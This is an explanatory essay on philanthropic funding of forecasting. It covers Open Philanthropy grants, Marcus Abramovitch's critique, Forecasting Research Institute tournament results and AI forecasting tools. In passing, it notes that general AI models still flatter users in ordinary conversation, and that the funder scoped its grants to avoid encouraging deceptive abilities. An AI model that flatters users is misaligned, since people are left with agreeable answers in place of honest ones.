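A savings account would probably earn more unless the platform pays interest, so the price may stay at 3 cents. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care a lot whether the risk was 1% or 3%. And if the catastrophe is bad enough, traders who correctly bet on it won't survive to collect their winnings.

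Customers of companies that sell AI forecasts can't easily tell whether a product is good at long-range questions, just as they can't easily notice subtle errors in general models. They can check a forecast about next month before renewing a contract, but not one about 2040.

Open benchmarks are hard to sell because anyone can read the results without paying. Private testing can attract customers, and Metaculus offers organizations custom evaluations of AI models in *Work With Us*. AI developers could also fund the public leaderboards, but the leaderboards would then take money from the companies whose models they evaluate.

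The same problem affects public forecasts. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that people are more likely to confront inconvenient information when it is public, and that public forecasts can improve public and private discussion. To do this, forecasts need reasoning that outsiders find convincing as well as a good track record. A company has little reason to publish that reasoning for free, especially if its clients are paying to know something before their competitors do.

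The success of private AI forecasters is little evidence about whether general models will become more honest, because a company can sell accurate probabilities while the underlying model still flatters people in ordinary conversation. The claim about flattery remains plausible.

The Foresight Institute was another possible donor for this neglected work. It called for proposals to automate research and forecasting, preferred open-source methods, and asked for-profit applicants to explain why they needed a grant. That question seems a better test than a general preference for nonprofits, because a company may produce something that everyone can use, as FutureSearch agreed to do, and a nonprofit may build something that a startup was about to sell.

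### Could the grants speed up AI?

Grants that help AI models reason better might also make them more capable, and so bring forward the dangers that Coefficient Giving wanted to reduce. It thought this could happen if projects produced useful training data, or if new benchmarks encouraged developers to chase higher scores. It still thought the overall effect was more likely to be good, because the sums were modest and the projects would focus on applying models rather than fundamentally improving them. It also expected the tools to make models more transparent, calibrated and truthful, and said it had defined the request's scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

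The point about money is persuasive for most of the grants, since $10 million is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. It is less persuasive for benchmarks, because the funder hoped that inexpensive public tests would change how large companies train their models. If one such test can get companies to compete on honesty, another can get them to compete on capability, so what a test rewards matters more than its cost.

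On this point the forecasting branch looks riskier than the sound-reasoning branch. Open Philanthropy cited evidence that forecasting accuracy improves with the computing power used in training, so scores on a forecasting benchmark partly reflect general capability, while a sycophancy test measures something that a more capable model may still lack. The clearest risk comes from the large question sets for training AI forecasters that Open Philanthropy invited applicants to build.

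*My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* also lists the risk that such tools could empower malicious actors. The funder's answer only partly addresses this, because a system that helps an official anticipate an attack might also help someone plan one, even if it has no deceptive abilities.

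## Did the funded forecasting improve any decisions?

Outsiders can trace at least one decision, Open Philanthropy's own $25 million call for better AI tests, partly to forecasting that the organization funded. Grantees claim far more influence, on AI companies and governments, but say that most of the evidence is confidential. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this at length in 2024, under Tereick's announcement of the program, and again in 2026, soon after it closed. Many participants, including critics, were successful forecasters or worked in the field.

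### Was it $100 million?

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that forecasting is mostly not useful. He estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on it, largely on platforms and tools, and said this spending had not demonstrably improved decisions. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and has made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket. He pointed out that he would gain status if people considered forecasting useful.

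That is about twice Open Philanthropy's total of about $50 million. Abramovitch was also counting other effective altruist money, such as investments in Manifold, which Open Philanthropy had not funded, according to Tereick. But Abramovitch gave no itemized list. When a commenter challenged one of his figures, he said he had used totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, which makes the gap harder to explain.

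Abramovitch wrote that the Good Judgment Project and the Swift Centre, a British group that makes forecasts for organizations, had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. The Swift Centre's head challenged this, saying that it had received no such sum and earned most of its money from clients, and Abramovitch accepted the correction. Open Philanthropy's support for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, also looks modest. It lists three grants to the company, totaling $456,500, for work on COVID-19, bird flu and power-seeking AI.

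Abramovitch's complaint about platforms is half right for Open Philanthropy. Roughly $20 million of its largest grants went to platforms, but about $16 million went to research by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Tereick had already made this point in 2024, in response to a critic who said the money had gone overwhelmingly to platforms.

### Where are the results?

Abramovitch wanted forecasting to show results like those of other causes, such as the roughly 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and AI bills that had passed or nearly passed. He could not name a forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision about anything donors ultimately care about. He compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans look for problems to solve with it. He argued that if the grants were long shots, donors should stop making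 them when the big success doesn't come. He suspected that the grants had continued because forecasting was fun and had become part of effective altruist culture.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied in the comments. He thought it fairer to compare forecasting research with think tanks or with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Many people each use such work a little, so its benefits are hard to add up. This explains why FRI cannot count lives saved, but it does not explain why FRI can name so few decisions that its work improved.

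A superforecaster who works as a grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which has also funded forecasting, shared much of Abramovitch's skepticism but thought it was too early to judge because the field had had very little time. That is a reasonable defense of FRI, which was just over three years old. It is a weaker defense of the field as a whole, because Open Philanthropy made its first forecasting grants in 2015.

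### What outsiders can check

Rosenberg's best public example is Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for AI tests. In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, participants who were worried about AI and those who were not had expected similar scores on the existing tests, so high scores would not settle their disagreement. Rosenberg said that this result partly inspired Open Philanthropy to look for tests that would.

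The call itself supports him, because in it Open Philanthropy cited the tournament for exactly this finding. It also mentioned a follow-up study as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests can change people's minds. Open Philanthropy then awarded $25 million.

This is real influence, but on FRI's own funder, and the call also paid for FRI's work on ForecastBench. The useful finding was agreement about the test scores between two groups who disagreed about the danger, rather than an accurate probability.

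GiveWell (2025) published a more detailed account of a decision-maker using forecasts. In early 2025 the US government was cutting foreign aid, and GiveWell wanted to know how large the gaps in health funding would be. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $144,000 for superforecasts on six questions, or $24,000 each. GiveWell also asked outside experts, its own staff and Metaculus.

The superforecasters expected US health aid in 2026 to be 52% of its 2024 level, with a rough 80% range of 18% to 73%. The outside experts' average was also 52%. GiveWell concluded that large cuts were plausible but did not put much weight on any specific number. It planned to collect more forecasts and use them as one of many pieces of information. GiveWell could probably have reached its conclusion from the experts alone, without buying the superforecasters' forecasts.

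Metaculus did worse, with only four people forecasting total US health aid despite Open Philanthropy's support for the platform. Their combined forecast for 2026 was 71%. A commenter on Abramovitch's post had put questions on Metaculus because he wanted the answers, but he usually got too few forecasts to change his mind.

Another commenter's example was research that Open Philanthropy had supported on how hard it would be to grow meat from animal cells. The commenter thought the research had plausibly moved millions of dollars to better options, such as campaigns against cages. Another participant was not sure that it had moved opinion in the right direction.

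Citations are easier to verify than effects on decisions. Rosenberg listed the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND reports, *The New York Times* and *The Economist* among the publications that had cited FRI. These citations show that FRI's research reaches people who write for policymakers and the public, but not that it changed any policymaker's decision.

### What they must take on trust

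Rosenberg said that FRI had informed AI companies' decisions about capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company must have as its models become more capable. He said FRI had also advised senior US national security officials, but he could share few details about either.

His other claims were weaker. He said ForecastBench had "generated interest" among senior national security officials. He also said FRI had given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and to US and British government bodies that work on AI, and was still in touch with them. A presentation gives forecasters access to decision-makers, who may still ignore what they hear.

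The Swift Centre's head similarly said that his group had worked with leading AI companies, though he could not give specifics about them, and that it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Confidentiality is normal in this kind of work, and there is no particular reason to think that either man was exaggerating. But both lead organizations that benefit if people believe them, and "informed" can mean anything from changing a policy to being cited in a footnote.

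Abramovitch suspected that using forecasting to help AI companies make decisions did more harm than good, because it might speed up dangerous technology. The Swift Centre's head replied that the work resembled testing models for dangerous behavior, and mentioned that he had been head of policy at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Another commenter noted that many other AI safety projects work with these companies, so the objection is not specific to forecasting.

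A controlled experiment would be more convincing than any of these accounts. An economist who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions. She already used forecasts to decide how large her own experiments should be.

### What should the money have bought?

Many of the critics wanted better forecasting grants, not an end to them. In 2024, Eli Lifland commented that effective altruists significantly overrated forecasting while the rest of the world significantly underrated it. Lifland belonged to the forecasting group Samotsvety and was affiliated with Sage, which builds forecasting tools. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants.

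He called Metaculus and INFER, a platform aimed at policymakers, "underwhelming" for their publicly observable impact per dollar. He judged them on their usefulness to important decision-makers, how active their users were and how well forecasters explained their answers. He allowed that the platforms might have private influence, but doubted that it made up the difference. Another reader of Tereick's announcement asked who read INFER's reports and whether its staff were in regular contact with senior officials. The reader pointed out that people who forecast for fun never see any of this, so they rarely discuss it.

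Lifland ranked the kinds of forecasting grant that he would find most exciting:

1. AI tools for forecasting and reasoning, such as those of FutureSearch
2. Forecasts of specific AI dangers by people with expertise, a strong forecasting record or ideally both
3. AI forecasting tournaments with large prizes
4. Questions that would expose the main disagreements among AI safety researchers

He did not claim that any of these was good enough for Open Philanthropy to fund. He also worried that even excellent AI forecasters would not persuade people, because beliefs often depend on status and social circles. The program later moved toward his first choice by funding FutureSearch and calling for AI forecasting proposals. Lifland said soon afterwards that his comment had probably overstated a few things, and that he was not confident that the program shouldn't exist.

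Ozzie Gooen, who also worked in the field, agreed with much of this but was more hopeful. He thought forecasting was too narrow a focus and that funders should support anything that helps people reason well. He compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely produces one big decision but keeps an organization on course. With $50 million, he would start by researching which projects were worth funding. Lifland replied that funders often learn more by trying things and adjusting.

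The Founders Pledge grantmaker doubted that further gains in precision were worth paying for, because no important institution outside finance would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. When the grantmaker investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed cared less about the forecasts than about the habits needed to make them, such as asking useful questions and stating disagreements openly. This is plausible, but it makes success harder to measure, because a Brier score measures only the accuracy of the think tank's forecasts, not whether its staff argue more productively than before.

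The Swift Centre's head agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it misspent on platforms and research. He would have spent a few hundred thousand dollars to keep platforms like Metaculus running and put money into direct advice for decision-makers. He said funders had never paid for such advice, and people then concluded that forecasting was useless. His argument is coherent, but the Swift Centre sells this kind of advice.

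A forecaster at the Swift Centre, speaking personally, would have preferred smaller and stranger projects, especially new ways for institutions to make decisions. The forecaster thought Coefficient Giving had often ignored the community that produced the most interesting ideas and given more money to established organizations.

Abramovitch doubted that crowds of forecasters add much, and thought that asking three smart people would be more useful. The economist answered that research on forecasting is how anyone knows how many people to ask. In her data, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and five forecasters were enough to get much of that benefit. Other adjustments cut the remaining error by about another 60%:

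remaining error = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the original

These forecasters often knew the methods and the subject well. Another commenter did not expect the same gains from technical questions on a general platform.

### Did the forecasters see AI coming?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the best test so far of whether the research that Open Philanthropy funded could have guided decisions about AI. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They deliberated in four stages, and FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

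FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether good short-range forecasters hold distinctive views about distant risks. If they do, a government might have some basis for choosing between an expert who fears extinction and one who doesn't.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI reported that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

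| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

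These four misses probably have a common cause, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would get all four wrong. That makes them weaker evidence than four unrelated misses. Still, an official who had relied on the superforecasters would have been badly prepared for the next three years of AI.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as FRI also reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

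Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple methods, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

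FRI also found no significant link between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The tournament has not shown whose estimate of extinction risk to believe, though more answers are due in 2030. In 2024 a critic complained that superforecasters were far less worried about existential risk than most effective altruists, and that this did not seem to have changed how effective altruists spent their money. Tereick replied that the tournament had certainly changed some people's beliefs, which in turn changed some career and funding decisions. Given the later results, it is not obvious that more people should have followed the superforecasters.

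Rosenberg admitted that he had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI. He thought documenting their mistakes was useful but said identifying the people worth trusting would help much more. FRI was trying to do this with a panel that makes repeated forecasts about AI.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, drew a similar lesson in his letter of March 2026. He wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Citing FRI's accuracy study, he added that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts had predicted, and that the experts had recently been more accurate than the superforecasters. Coefficient Giving's leaders had begun paying more attention to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon. FRI's research may have contributed to that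 change by showing how wrong the forecasters had been, but Berger also cited direct measurements of what AI models can do.

### Was it too much for one funder?

Tereick replied in 2024 that forecasting did not need to become a huge industry to justify its 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending. The share was still below 1.6% in 2025.

Forecasting's 1% share of the grants would have covered its cost if it had made the other 99% just over 1% more effective. Rosenberg made a similar argument about the billions of dollars that governments and donors spend on AI policy. Tereick confirmed that Open Philanthropy made the earlier grants partly to improve its own decisions. But nobody in either debate estimated how much better the funder's other grants had become.

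Gooen thought effective altruists might reasonably spend 5–30% of their resources on research and tools for their own use, and perhaps a fifth of that on developing better methods. That is 1–6% of the total, so even a supporter's range starts at about what Open Philanthropy was spending.

Abramovitch's comparison with malaria nets and hens also had a weakness. One commenter pointed out that most forecasting money came from budgets for AI and the long-term future, so it would probably not have gone to nets or hens otherwise. The relevant alternative was other work on AI risk. Lifland had compared the forecasting grants with that work two years earlier, and most of them had fared poorly.

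### Reactions to the closure

Abramovitch was happy to see the fund close, but he predicted that Coefficient Giving would still make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. He had no opinion on whether they should come from a separate fund. Another commenter thought that closing the fund would make the remaining grants more useful, because each would presumably have to meet the same standards as other grants from the fund that paid for it.

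Sempere, whose newsletter was losing a grant, wrote in its April issue that prediction markets are hard to connect to real decisions, so their operators may be tempted to turn them into casinos. Sempere thought stock markets had solved this problem, because investors who back a company that succeeds share in the gains.

Rosenberg said FRI would publish a fuller response to these criticisms, but it does not seem to have done so by early December 2026.
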